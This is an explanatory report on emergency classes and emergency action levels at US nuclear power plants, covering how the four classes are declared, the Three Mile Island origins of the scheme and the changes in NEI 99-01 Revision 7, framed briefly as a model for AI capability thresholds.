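# Emergency action levels at nuclear power plants, and what they would require of AI warning indicators

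## The four emergency classes and who declares them

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects commercial reactors, requires every operating nuclear power plant in the United States to keep a written scheme for ranking emergencies by how serious they are. The four ranks, called emergency classes, are Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. The company that owns the plant works out in advance which conditions would put the plant in each class. The exact thresholds, such as a radiation reading or a number of minutes without electricity, are its emergency action levels (EALs). The NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* describes EALs as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers" for placing a plant in one of the classes.

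Once staff see that the plant has crossed an emergency action level (EAL), they have to declare the matching emergency class within minutes. The declaration triggers a response that the plant's owner, the state and the surrounding counties planned long before. AI developers now also set thresholds in advance, for model capabilities that should trigger stronger safeguards. They can draw on more than four decades of experience in making such thresholds work at nuclear plants.

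### How a reactor accident reaches the public

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Operators can stop that reaction in seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms, known as fission products, are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. This decay heat is roughly 6 percent of full power at the moment of shutdown and about half a percent a day later, which in a large reactor is still around 15 megawatts. Operators therefore have to keep cooling the fuel long after shutdown, which at most plants requires pumps and electricity to run or control them. If cooling fails for long enough, the water around the fuel boils away, the fuel overheats, and fission products escape from it.

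Three physical layers, called fission product barriers, separate the fuel from the people outside. The first is the fuel cladding, the metal tubes that hold the uranium. The second is the reactor coolant system, which includes the reactor vessel and the piping that carries its cooling water. The third is containment, the strong, leak-tight structure around both. Radioactive material has to get past all three to cause a large release from the reactor.

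The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011 followed this path. According to *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, the earthquake shut down the three running reactors, as it should have. The earthquake and tsunami together then disabled most of the site's electrical power, from the grid and from its own generators, and the long outage led to core damage in all three reactors.

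Radiation doses in American emergency plans are in rem, a unit that weights the energy a body absorbs by its effect on health. One rem is 1,000 millirem, or 10 millisieverts in the international unit. The following figures come from *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* (Lochbaum, 2015), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Nuclear workers may normally receive up to 5 rem a year. In an emergency, managers can send them into as much as 25 rem to save lives, but only volunteers may receive more. About half the people who received a dose of 400 to 450 rem would die within 30 days.

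In its protective action guides, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advises officials to protect people who are projected to receive 1 to 5 rem in the early phase of an accident, about a hundredth of the lethal dose or less. These doses are too low to cause radiation sickness, but they may somewhat raise the chance of cancer later in life.

### The four classes

According to the NRC's *Emergency Classification*, the four classes group events by their actual or potential consequences and by the response that follows on and off the site. The table below condenses the agency's definitions. Its last column follows a loss of electrical power through all four classes at the Edwin I. Hatch plant in Georgia, whose emergency plan Lochbaum used as his example. NRC rules require at least two backup sources of power on the site for essential circuits, so a loss of power can worsen in several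 stages.

| Class | State of the plant | Release expected | Example: losing power at Hatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety could be slipping, or there is a sign of a security threat | None that calls for action offsite, unless safety systems degrade further | No grid power to essential circuits for more than 15 minutes |
| Alert | Safety has fallen substantially or could do so, or a security event threatens staff or equipment | Minimal, far below the EPA guides | Only one backup source left |
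| Site Area Emergency | Major failures, actual or likely, of functions that protect the public, or malicious acts that could cause them | Below the EPA guides beyond the site boundary | The last backup source fails too |
| General Emergency | Substantial core damage, actual or about to happen, with potential for an uncontrolled release, or staff have lost physical control of the plant | Above the EPA guides beyond the site | A prolonged loss of both grid and onsite power |

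Each class also has a stated purpose, and these purposes explain the differences between the classes better than the definitions do. Declaring an Unusual Event warns operators and requires them to handle information about the problem systematically. Declaring an Alert ensures that emergency staff are available and that outside authorities get current information about the plant. At a Site Area Emergency, staff fill the response centers, teams go out to measure radiation, and the people who would run an evacuation report to their posts, though an evacuation may not be needed. Declaring a General Emergency starts protective actions for the public that planners chose beforehand.

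A plant can reach any of the four classes without having released radioactive material. The definition of a General Emergency, the highest class, covers core damage that "shortly will" occur as well as damage that has occurred, and containment may still be intact. The lower classes give people time to prepare with little disruption. An unnecessary Alert might take up an evening of some engineers' time. A General Emergency can do more harm because evacuation can itself hurt people. For this reason, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a set of rule changes proposed in July 2026, argues for keeping prompt, predetermined evacuation for only the most severe accidents. A scheme with one alarm would have to trade late warnings against needless evacuations at a single threshold. Four classes let the plant warn early without starting an evacuation.

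*Emergency Classification Levels* (2024), a sheet for the news media from the Arizona Emergency Information Network, uses much plainer language and describes both an Unusual Event and an Alert as a "minor problem". The public need do nothing in the first case and probably nothing in the second. At the next level, sirens will sound if people need to act. The NRC's wording for an Alert, which involves a substantial loss of plant safety, sounds more serious because it describes the condition of the plant rather than the danger to the public. Such a loss can occur with almost no risk to anyone living nearby.

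Most declarations are Unusual Events, the lowest class. In 2013, by Lochbaum's count, American plants declared 29 Unusual Events, three Alerts, and nothing higher. When he wrote in January 2015, the most recent Site Area Emergency had been in February 2006, at the LaSalle plant in Illinois. After an automatic shutdown, workers could not at first confirm that three control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the reaction, had gone fully into the core. The rule-makers had evidently decided that being unable to tell whether a reactor is off is enough to justify a serious class, even without evidence of damage.

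### From a general description to an exact threshold

The class definitions are too broad to use in a control room. Competent engineers could disagree about what counts as "major failures of plant functions," so the scheme narrows the definitions in two steps.

The first step is the initiating condition, a general description of an event that warrants a particular class. *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question* (Young, 2026), a query that the industry put to the NRC in June, gives one for a Site Area Emergency: an inability to shut down the reactor that causes a challenge to cooling the core or removing its heat. This is much narrower than the class definition, but operators can't read a "challenge" directly from a gauge. The second step, the EAL, names the specific indications at that plant, and the values, at which the initiating condition counts as met. In the Hatch example,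 the initiating condition is a loss of grid power to essential circuits. The EAL specifies which circuits and for how long, and an operator can check both with a status panel and a clock.

The NEI guidance directs whoever is classifying an event to read the EAL together with its notes, the written explanation of its technical basis, and the operating modes in which it applies. The operating mode matters because a reading that is alarming at full power may mean little in a reactor that has been cold for a month.

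Accidents rarely match only one EAL. A fire may cut power, damage a pump and set off a radiation monitor, and each of these may match an EAL in a different class. The most serious condition met decides the class. In Lochbaum's example, a plant that meets four conditions for an Unusual Event and one for a Site Area Emergency is in a Site Area Emergency. This rule favors caution, and it means staff don't have to weigh different kinds of problems against each other while trying to fix them.

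NEI publishes a generic set of initiating conditions and EALs, NEI 99-01, which each owner adapts to its plant's equipment. The NRC endorsed the latest version, Revision 7 (September 2024), in *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025). The endorsement makes the industry's method acceptable, but an owner may propose another if it can show the NRC that the alternative meets the regulations.

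### Who declares and who protects the public

The NRC wrote its short regulations on this subject after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The central provision is paragraph (b)(4) of section 50.47 in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.47(b)(4)). The July 2026 text in eCFR's *Emergency plans* requires the plant to use a standard classification and action level scheme, based on the state of its systems and on what it is releasing. It also requires state and local plans to rely on information from the plant's owner in deciding the minimum first steps to take offsite.

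Appendix E to Part 50 names the four emergency classes. The August 2026 text in CustomsMobile's *Appendix E to Part 50* requires EALs to draw on conditions and instruments inside the plant as well as on radiation monitoring. The owner has to discuss and agree on the first set of EALs with state and local governments, obtain the NRC's approval, and review the EALs with those governments every year.

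Some of this may change because the July 2026 proposal would let every reactor type follow a separate, performance-based set of emergency rules, which certain smaller and newer designs can already use. The NRC had not adopted the proposal by late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor rules under the same executive order.

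The plant's owner has the power to declare an emergency, and in the first minutes the shift manager exercises it. The shift manager is the senior operator in charge of the control room crew, and acts as emergency director until a more senior manager takes over. An accident can begin at any hour, so the power goes first to someone who is already on shift and reading the instruments. Hatch's plan calls for at least 26 people on shift, not counting much of the security force, with another 17 able to join them within an hour. The emergency director then oversees the plant's response centers and is its point of contact with local, state and federal authorities.

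State and local governments decide whether the public should shelter or evacuate, as Lochbaum explained, and in practice the decision often falls to the governor. The plant's owner makes a recommendation, and the NRC may add its own advice. Under Appendix E, those governments also control the sirens and other public alerts. According to NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, state response directors can extend protective actions beyond the planning zones around the plant.

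The NRC approves the scheme, inspects how the plant uses it, and monitors events from an operations center that it staffs around the clock. In an emergency, a data link sends the NRC selected readings from the plant's computers in near real time. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reviews whether state and local plans for the area outside the plant are adequate and whether officials could carry them out. The NRC relies on those findings when it decides whether to license a plant, and in a licensing case FEMA's finding stands unless someone rebuts it. At least once every two years, the plant and the state and local governments hold a joint exercise, in which NRC inspectors evaluate the plant's staff and FEMA evaluates the public authorities.

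The weakness of this division of labor is that the first steps to protect the public depend on a declaration by a company with strong commercial reasons to hope none is needed. The argument for it is that the company has the instruments and the people who understand them, and any outside body would have to wait for the same readings. The safeguard is to leave the company as little discretion as possible in interpreting those readings, which is why the governments that will act on a declaration examine the thresholds first.

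Disagreements between higher authorities are harder to settle in advance. During the Fukushima accident, the US government advised Americans within 50 miles of the plant to leave, which was further than the Japanese authorities had gone for their own citizens. Lochbaum wanted some American exercises to rehearse a similar disagreement between the NRC and a governor, partly to find out whether the NRC would disagree publicly.

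The shift manager compares plant readings with criteria set beforehand, rather than judging the danger under pressure. Engineers, regulators and state officials have already argued over how much danger a given reading represents and what the county should do about it, with time to check the calculations. NEI's guidance is meant to lead two plants that face similar events to declare the same emergency class, whoever is on duty.

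## How Three Mile Island led to the four-class scheme

The four classes date from the months after the accident at Three Mile Island (TMI), a two-reactor plant ten miles southeast of Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, the crew of Unit 2 had readings within minutes that pointed to a serious leak, but nobody declared an emergency for almost three hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at TMI (the Kemeny Commission) reconstructed the morning's events from plant records and the crew's testimony.

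### Three hours without a declaration

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's own cooling water heated up, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let some of the water out. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed five seconds later, when the pressure had dropped, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel showed that the power used to open the valve was off, and the operators assumed that the valve had closed.

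Two minutes into the accident, large emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut one off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He saw that the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, was high and still rising. His training had taught him to avoid filling the whole system with water, because its pressure then becomes hard to control. Steam was soon forming in the reactor and pushing water into the pressurizer, so the level there stayed high while the reactor emptied. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity.

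The control room had several other signs of what was happening.

| Time | What the instruments showed | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|---|
| First two hours | The drain pipe below the relief valve was far hotter than normal | Heat left over from the valve's brief opening |
| 4:11 | High water in the sump at the bottom of containment | They did not connect it with a reactor leak, and later stopped the sump pumps because they did not know where the water came from |
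| 4:20 | More neutrons in the core than normal, a sign of steam there | They did not recognize it |
| Shortly after 5:00 | The main coolant pumps shook violently because they were pumping steam as well as water | They feared for the pumps and had shut off all four by 5:41 |
| About 6:00 | Radiation alarms inside containment, the early warning of ruptured fuel cladding | Managers discussed the situation by telephone |

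The plant already had exact written temperature thresholds for the drain pipe. One procedure listed 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another required operators to close a backup valve at 130°F. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of around 230°F, and recorded temperatures reached 285°F. But the pipe often ran close to 200°F because one of the valves above it leaked slightly, and Zewe had seen it go just over. The crew had grown used to readings near 200°F, so crossing that threshold no longer alarmed them.

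About 100 alarms sounded within minutes, which made things worse. One operator later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. George Kunder, the unit's technical superintendent, arrived at about 4:45 and saw a high water level together with low pressure, a combination he had never seen before. The commission concluded that the operators should have recognized a leak from the falling pressure and steady temperature, and it put much of the blame on their training.

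In the conference call shortly after 6:00, a representative of the reactor's manufacturer asked whether the backup valve was shut. Someone closed it at 6:22, which ended the leak. The commission could not establish whether the question from outside the control room led to the closure, since one operator testified that the crew had run out of other ideas.

By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core stood above the water. A technician with a portable detector had found radiation of up to 1 rem an hour in the auxiliary building, next to containment. Shortly before 7:00, Kunder and Zewe declared a site emergency, which the plant's plan required when an event threatened an uncontrolled release of radioactivity to the immediate surroundings. At 7:20 a monitor high in the containment building read 8 rem an hour. Its lead shielding was designed to cut the radiation a hundredfold, so the staff took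 the true level to be about 800 rem an hour. Gary Miller, the station manager, declared a general emergency at 7:24.

Both declarations came after radiation had shown that the fuel was damaged. The earlier signs all concerned the cooling system, and a declaration based on them could have come while the fuel was still intact.

### Who heard, and what the plans lacked

Plant staff telephoned the state after declaring the site emergency, and the state called the surrounding counties. The call to the NRC's regional office reached an answering service, which phoned two officials at home, but both were on their way to work. The agency learned of the accident when the office opened at 7:45. Paul Doutrich, the mayor of Harrisburg, first heard of it at 9:15, from a radio station in Boston. When a local reporter asked what a general emergency was, a spokesman for the plant's owner called it a "red-tape"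 requirement.

At the time, the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.101 advised sorting emergencies into five classes. A personnel emergency involved injured or contaminated workers, and an emergency alert covered warnings of possible trouble, such as a bomb threat. The three higher classes were plant, site and general emergencies, ranked mainly by how far the effects might spread. Owners and governments did not apply any one system consistently. The commission found that some of the written plans for the area around TMI differed in how they classified accidents and in their rules for notifying officials.

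It also found that the NRC and its predecessor had given emergency planning a low priority, partly because they trusted the reactors' safeguards and partly because they did not want to worry the public. At TMI, the NRC required a plan for only 2 miles around the plant. Pennsylvania required a plan for 5 miles, but none of the communities within that distance had its own. During the accident, officials hurriedly drew up evacuation plans for 10 and 20 miles.

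Officials also disagreed about what kind of evidence should count. On Friday, March 30, Pennsylvania's radiation protection bureau told the governor that measured radiation levels called for no protective action. The same morning, the NRC's chairman recommended that pregnant women and young children leave the area because he worried about what the plant might still release. The governor followed the chairman's advice for the area within 5 miles of the plant. Measurements outside the fence would have put the accident in a low emergency class that day, even though the condition of the core would have justified a high one.

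### The draft of September 1979

Less than six months after the accident, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued interim guidelines to replace the old classes. Its *Draft Emergency Action Level Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plants* (1979), usually known as NUREG-0610, set out the four classes used today, with the third still called Site Emergency. For each class, it listed the actions that the plant's owner should take and those that state and local authorities should take.

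The larger change was a list of example initiating conditions for each class, which every owner was to turn into specific instrument readings for its own plant. Many of the examples move to a higher class as a problem grows or lasts. If instruments showed that an extra 0.1 percent of the fuel had failed within 30 minutes, the plant had an Unusual Event, and at 1 percent it had an Alert. Losing all AC power was an Alert at first and a Site Emergency after 15 minutes. One example of a General Emergency was the loss of two of the three fission product barriers with a potential loss of the third, so plants were to act on a possible release without waiting to measure one.

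NUREG-0610 gave two reasons for having low emergency classes. A minor event can become serious if an operator makes a mistake or more equipment fails, and it can also be the first sign of a serious problem that nobody has yet understood. Both were true at Three Mile Island. Calls about Unusual Events would also test the telephone links at unscheduled times.

The first example on the Unusual Event list was the start of the emergency core cooling system. At TMI the system's large pumps came on two minutes into the accident. Under the new list the crew would have had to notify the authorities promptly, whatever they believed about the water level. Other examples would have helped less. A relief valve that failed to close was also an Unusual Event, but the crew thought theirs had closed. A Site Emergency required a "known" loss of coolant greater than the pumps could replace, and nobody knew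 this was happening. Examples that need no diagnosis are the most likely to work when a crew has misunderstood the plant.

### The objections

The nuclear industry objected to this kind of example. In *Comments on NUREG-0610 "Draft Emergency Action Level Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plants"*, Ward (1979) asked the NRC on behalf of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, to drop the Unusual Event class. He pointed out that a false signal sometimes starts emergency cooling, and that operators would have to call the authorities before they could check, then call again to say that nothing was wrong. He proposed an "in-plant occurrence" class instead, with each owner and local officials agreeing on which events the officials wanted to hear about.

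Ward applied both schemes to recent events, and the industry's version usually gave a lower class.

| Event | Under NUREG-0610 | Under the industry's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| North Anna, September 1979: release inside the auxiliary building | Unusual Event | In-plant occurrence |
| Prairie Island, October 1979: ruptured steam generator tube | Probably Site Emergency | Emergency alert |
| Browns Ferry, 1975: fire that disabled emergency cooling | Site Emergency, or General if core cooling failed | In-plant occurrence, rising to site emergency |

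He accepted that Three Mile Island belonged in the highest class under either scheme, even though it caused no real harm offsite, because staff have to classify an accident while it is happening, based on what they think it could release.

Ward objected more deeply to the example conditions themselves. He thought they would make good training material, but that turning them into fixed instrument readings would stereotype accidents and create an arbitrary rule. He believed staff should judge each situation on its own. This is the strongest case against emergency action levels, since no list can cover every accident. But the crew at TMI judged the situation on its own, from their instruments, and were wrong for more than two hours. Staff still need judgement in an accident nobody expected, but fixed readings can oblige them to call for help while they are still working out what is happening.

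Other critics worried about too many warnings. The NRC filed their letters with the Office of Emergency Preparedness' *Review of "Basis for Emergency Action Levels for Nuclear Power Facilities"* (1979), from emergency planners in Fulton, New York. An engineer at Baltimore Gas and Electric called the draft "total overkill and total overreaction" and warned of a "cry wolf" effect. Two nuclear engineers at the University of Virginia feared that officials would stop responding if they received frequent calls about trivial events. They asked whether a ten-minute fire in a trash basket would count, and they expected far more Unusual Events than the NRC's estimate of one or two a year for each reactor. By Lochbaum's count, the actual rate in 2013 was well below the NRC's estimate, though the conditions for declaring an Unusual Event were narrower by then.

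Most of the state and local officials whose letters are in the same file welcomed the draft, and some wanted it stricter. The Fulton office thought the draft removed much of the ambiguity about when to notify, but asked the NRC to replace "promptly" with "immediately" because the notification it had experienced was "anything but prompt." One county director in Iowa doubted that he needed four classes and would have dropped the Site Emergency class.

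Critics on all sides objected to two sets of numbers in the draft. The first was the expected frequency of each class, the lowest being less than one General Emergency in about 5,000 years for each reactor. A physicist at a Chicago campaign group asked why anyone would prepare for something so rare, and New York's health department asked how it could justify a siren network given those odds. The second was the limits on possible releases, which the draft set in curies, a unit of the amount of radioactive material. The limit was 10 curies of iodine-131 or its equivalent for an Alert and 1,000 for a Site Emergency. The dose people receive from a given amount depends on the site and the weather, so California's emergency office, the Food and Drug Administration and Ward all wanted the classes tied to doses.

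The NRC accepted some of this in the final version, published in November 1980. It dropped the frequencies and curie limits, and its descriptions of the higher classes instead compared expected releases with the EPA's protective action guides. It kept the Unusual Event class and the example conditions but tightened the wording. Emergency cooling now counted only if it discharged water into the reactor vessel, and a fire counted only if it was within the plant. The NRC also renamed the Site Emergency the Site Area Emergency.

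### From guidance to regulation

While the comments came in, the NRC was writing a rule to make emergency plans part of licensing decisions. Its proposal, *Emergency Planning*, would have required the NRC to approve state and local plans before a new plant could operate. Existing plants might have had to reduce power or shut down if the NRC had not approved the plans for the surrounding area within 180 days. The staff admitted that they had written the proposal too fast for the usual careful review.

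They also acknowledged its weaknesses. A congressional subcommittee chairman had asked whether federal approval created only an "illusion of protection," since New York's plan had approval even though three counties near the Indian Point plant had no plan for a nuclear accident. The staff worried that a state or county could block a plant by refusing to plan. This later happened at Shoreham on Long Island, where Suffolk County withdrew from emergency planning in 1983 and the completed plant never entered commercial service.

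The final rule, published in August 1980, required a standard classification and action level scheme. The version of the four classes that the NRC completed that November became an appendix to NUREG-0654, the joint NRC and FEMA guidance on judging emergency plans. Plant owners then shared the same classes and list of examples, but each still had to decide how to turn the examples into readings, so similar plants could end up with different thresholds.

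The Nuclear Management and Resources Council, an industry group that later became part of NEI, addressed that problem in 1992 with NUMARC/NESP-007. The document gave sample emergency action levels for each initiating condition, along with the operating modes in which they applied and the reasoning behind them. It also put the fission product barriers into a single matrix. The NRC endorsed it the same year as an alternative to the 1980 list. NEI 99-01 later replaced it, and the version the NRC endorsed in 2003 added conditions for reactors that are shut down or refueling, permanently closed plants, and used fuel in dry storage.

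## Turning plant conditions into emergency action levels

Each initiating condition in NEI 99-01 has a short code, such as SU1. The first letter gives the recognition category, or kind of problem, and the second gives the emergency class: U for Unusual Event, A for Alert, S for Site Area Emergency and G for General Emergency. SU1 is the first system malfunction listed for an Unusual Event. Each entry also includes the operating modes in which the condition applies, one or more EALs, notes for the user, and a written basis.

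### The parts of an entry

A working plant uses six recognition categories. Category A covers abnormal radiation, C covers problems during cold shutdown or refueling, and E covers used fuel in dry storage. F covers the fission product barriers, H covers hazards such as fires, earthquakes and attacks, and S covers malfunctions of plant systems.

The operating mode determines which categories the crew consults. S and F apply while the reactor is running, starting up, or shut down but still hot. C replaces them once the coolant is below about 200°F, when workers may have opened systems for maintenance and may be relying on temporary instruments. A and H apply in every mode. If an accident changes the mode, the crew uses the mode the plant was in when the event began, because otherwise an automatic shutdown could take the reactor out of the mode in which the EAL applied.

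Most EALs are based on an instrument reading or equipment status, but they can also be based on an event that someone sees, the result of a calculation, or the crew's entry into a particular emergency procedure. Many apply only if the condition lasts for a set time, most often 15 minutes, which screens out momentary faults and gives operators a chance to fix the problem. The emergency director should declare the emergency as soon as it is clear that the condition will last that long, rather than wait for the time to run out. If a radioactive release is under way and nobody knows when it started, the crew assumes that it has already lasted the set time.

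The basis explains why the condition belongs in its class and how to interpret the threshold. SU1, for example, concerns the loss of "capability" to supply power from the grid. According to its basis, a grid connection counts as available even if the plant is not drawing power from it. The basis may clarify an EAL but must not change its meaning, because a crew in a hurry may look only at a wallboard, a large chart of the scheme. In comments on a draft of Revision 6, NRC staff wanted wallboards to show every part of an entry except the basis, which had to be within easy reach.

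### From a generic entry to a plant's own value

NEI 99-01 has blanks, such as "(site-specific emergency buses)" and "(site-specific value)", and developer notes that explain how each plant owner should fill them in. NEI advises owners to stay close to the generic wording, which shortens the NRC's review, and strongly discourages them from adopting only the parts they like.

For example, the loss of vital DC power is a Site Area Emergency. Vital DC power comes from batteries and runs the instruments and controls of the safety systems. To set the EAL, the owner finds the lowest voltage at which that equipment works properly, then adds a margin of at least 15 minutes of operation. Revision 6 gives a typical figure of 1.75 volts per cell, or 105 volts for a battery of 60 cells. The EAL at such a plant would be a reading below 105 volts on all vital DC circuits for 15 minutes or longer. NEI (2024)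 dropped the typical figure from Revision 7 so that owners would base the voltage on their own equipment.

Sometimes a plant lacks the instrument that the generic entry assumes. In a pressurized water reactor, the most common American type, one sign of a badly cooled core is a water level near the middle of the fuel. If the plant's level gauge cannot read that low, the owner uses the lowest reading on the scale, as long as it is at or below the top of the fuel. Otherwise, the owner leaves out water level and relies on the temperature where coolant leaves the core, with a threshold of about 1,200°F.

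Owners need the NRC's approval to convert to a scheme based on a new revision. The owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania applied in March 2015 to base its scheme on Revision 6, and was still supplementing the application in January 2016. The NRC approved the change by amending the licenses of both reactors. For smaller changes, the owner first decides, under the rule 10 CFR 50.54(q), whether the change would make the emergency plan less effective. The owner needs the NRC's prior approval only if it would.

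Changes to the basis document go through the same evaluation, since the emergency director may rely on it during an accident. NEI also wants owners to check changes to operating procedures, because many EALs take their values from those procedures. Without this check, an engineer who adjusts a number in a cooling procedure could change an emergency threshold without noticing.

### What an instrument must be able to do

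An EAL depends on the accuracy of its instrument, so the threshold has to be on the instrument's scale and within its calibrated range. Revision 6 rules out thresholds such as "off-scale high" because operators may not be able to tell that reading from an instrument failure. The instrument does not need to be safety-grade or have emergency power, but it should be reliable and receive routine maintenance.

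NEI (2012) removed radiation monitors at the edge of the site from the generic EALs, partly because plants might not maintain them as carefully as plant equipment. Many plants had no such monitors, and weather and other outside factors could affect the readings. The monitors measure radiation closer to the public than any instrument in the reactor building, but doubts about their accuracy outweighed that advantage.

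The crew also needs to get the reading quickly, preferably without leaving the control room. NRC staff objected to earthquake thresholds that depended on someone retrieving a recording from an instrument elsewhere in the plant. Revision 7 adds a fallback for when the earthquake monitor is out of service. It requires that people in the control room feel shaking and that the shift manager confirm the earthquake by some other suitable means.

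The crew must be able to finish the assessment within the time allowed for classifying an event. That includes any check that the reading is real, such as comparing it with a second instrument or sending someone to look. Working out what percentage of control room displays had failed would take too long, so the EAL for a loss of indications covers a short list of vital measurements, such as reactor power and water level. It applies if operators cannot find one or more of these values anywhere in the control room.

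Revision 6 did not always meet these requirements. One Site Area Emergency threshold for pressurized water reactors in cold shutdown depended on the water level in the large coolant pipes. Plants often measured this with temporary instruments, some of which could not read low enough or became unreliable near the bottom of their range. Under the developer notes, those plants were to leave the threshold out. In Revision 7, NEI replaced it with a loss of cooling flow that is caused by falling water level and lasts more than 30 minutes. Operators at every plant can see this loss from the control room. The new threshold detects the loss of flow instead of the low water level that causes it, but the flow stops very soon after the level falls too far, so little warning is lost.

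### Losing AC power, class by class

Much of a plant's safety equipment runs on alternating current (AC) from emergency buses, circuits that can draw on either the grid or the plant's own diesel generators. When NEI prepared Revision 6, it reviewed risk studies from several plants and found that a long loss of all AC power contributed significantly to the risk of core damage at many reactors. The scheme therefore has a threshold for loss of AC power in each of the four classes. The table shows the Revision 6 thresholds for a reactor that is running, starting up, or shut down but still hot.

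| Entry | Condition | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| SU1, Unusual Event | Loss of all offsite AC power capability to the emergency buses | 15 minutes or longer |
| SA1, Alert | Only one AC power source left, so that losing it would cut all AC power to safety systems | 15 minutes or longer |
| SS1, Site Area Emergency | Loss of all offsite and all onsite AC power to the emergency buses | 15 minutes or longer |
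| SG1, General Emergency | The same total loss, plus either a forecast that no emergency bus will regain power in time or signs that the core is not losing enough heat | A number of hours set for each site, for the forecast; none for the signs of poor cooling |

The number of hours in SG1 comes from the plant's station blackout analysis, which estimates how long the plant can cope without any AC power. Suppose a plant has two diesel generators and a coping time of four hours. A storm cuts off the grid at 2:00 a.m., and both generators start. The plant meets the threshold for an Unusual Event at 2:15. One generator fails at 3:00, which leads to an Alert at 3:15. The other fails at 3:30, and the plant reaches a Site Area Emergency at 3:45. At 4:00, repair crews report that they do not expect to restore any power before 8:00. The coping time ends at 7:30, so the emergency director should declare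 a General Emergency at once, even though the fuel may still be covered with water.

The forecast gives state and local officials more time to protect people. NEI wanted SG1 to take effect before the thresholds based on damage to the fission product barriers. It also told emergency directors to be realistic and not to delay the declaration because of a repair that would probably fail.

A plant does not have to pass through the classes in order. If all its diesel generators are out of service and only one grid connection remains, the event starts as an Alert. At a site with several reactors, power from a neighboring unit can count as a source if written procedures allow operators to connect it within 15 minutes. The class also depends on the operating mode. In cold shutdown, a total loss of AC power for 15 minutes is only an Alert, because the fuel gives off less heat and there is usually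 plenty of water.

In Revision 7, NEI removed the forecast from SG1. A General Emergency under SG1 now requires a total loss of AC power together with signs that the core is not getting enough cooling. NEI reasoned that the old coping time is no longer a good guide, because after Fukushima the NRC required plants to have equipment and strategies for keeping the fuel cool through a long loss of power. A plant may therefore be able to keep its fuel cool well past the time in its original analysis.

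At the plant in the example, the emergency director would no longer declare a General Emergency at 4:00. The plant would stay at a Site Area Emergency for as long as cooling continued, and nearby residents might avoid an unnecessary evacuation. But the change makes timely warning depend more on the backup equipment. If that equipment failed later, officials would not get a General Emergency declaration until the core was already in danger, and could lose several hours of preparation. This risk is smaller because losing all AC power and all vital DC power for 15 minutes is still a General Emergency, and the emergency director can still declare one on judgement.

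### What Revision 7 removed

Revision 7 took several years to reach plants. NEI (2021) had sent a draft to NRC staff by May 2021 and issued the final version in September 2024. The NRC opened a 30-day comment period on March 10, 2025, according to its Federal Register notice (*Regulatory Guide*, 2025), and endorsed the revision on September 25 in Revision 7 of Regulatory Guide 1.101.

The NRC encourages plants to use the latest guidance, but the endorsement does not require them to switch, so plants can keep using schemes based on different revisions. As a result, the same event may count as an emergency at one plant and not at another, which works against NEI's aim of having similar plants declare the same class.

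Most of the differences are in the lower classes, where NEI removed many thresholds and moved three Alerts down to Unusual Events. The table lists some of the main changes.

| Event | Revision 6 | Revision 7 | NEI's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of more than twice the plant's normal limit for 60 minutes | Unusual Event | No emergency | Very minor loss of control; the lowest release threshold is now 1 percent of the lower EPA dose guide |
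| Unplanned loss of coolant for 15 minutes in cold shutdown | Unusual Event | No emergency | Cool reactor, plenty of water and many staff on site |
| Coolant leak above a set rate for 15 minutes in a hot reactor | Unusual Event | No emergency | The barrier thresholds cover more serious leaks |
| Loss of a vital control room reading for 15 minutes, with no other major disturbance | Unusual Event | No emergency | Plants have procedures for dealing with it |
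| Laboratory sample showing a liquid release above a dose threshold | Alert | No emergency | The result may take several hours |
| Radiation that impedes access to equipment needed to run or shut down the plant | Alert | Unusual Event | Staff can respond without the full emergency organization |

NEI applied much the same test to most of the deletions: whether the risk was low enough that the plant could reasonably go without a declaration, whether ordinary procedures could deal with the event, and whether another EAL would apply if it got worse. For instance, a tornado on the site no longer counts as an emergency by itself, but if it cuts the plant off from the grid for 15 minutes, the plant declares an Unusual Event for the loss of power.

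NEI argued that the liquid sample was too slow to use, because collecting it in the field, taking it to a laboratory and analyzing it would take longer than the 15 minutes allowed for an assessment. Revision 6 weakens this argument, because it started the 15 minutes only when the result was available. But a threshold that takes hours to check still gives little early warning. NEI also pointed out that water contaminated enough to cross the threshold would probably have come from a reactor with damaged fuel, and another EAL would already have applied.

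The emergency level for a failed shutdown has been lowered twice. Under Revision 5, if the automatic shutdown failed but operators shut the reactor down from the control console, the event was an Alert. NEI's comparison shows that Revision 6 lowered it to an Unusual Event and Revision 7 removed it from the scale. If the attempt from the console also failed, the event was a Site Area Emergency under Revision 5, an Alert under Revision 6 and an Unusual Event under Revision 7. NEI argued for the latest change on the grounds that plants have other ways to stop the reaction before any barrier is in danger. If those all fail and cooling is threatened, the event is still a Site Area Emergency.

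These changes should reduce calls about events that plants can handle themselves, which addresses the concern of critics in 1979 that officials would stop paying attention. The argument is strongest for cold shutdown because, during a refueling outage, a plant usually has a large operations and technical staff on site around the clock. An Unusual Event would mostly call up people who are already there.

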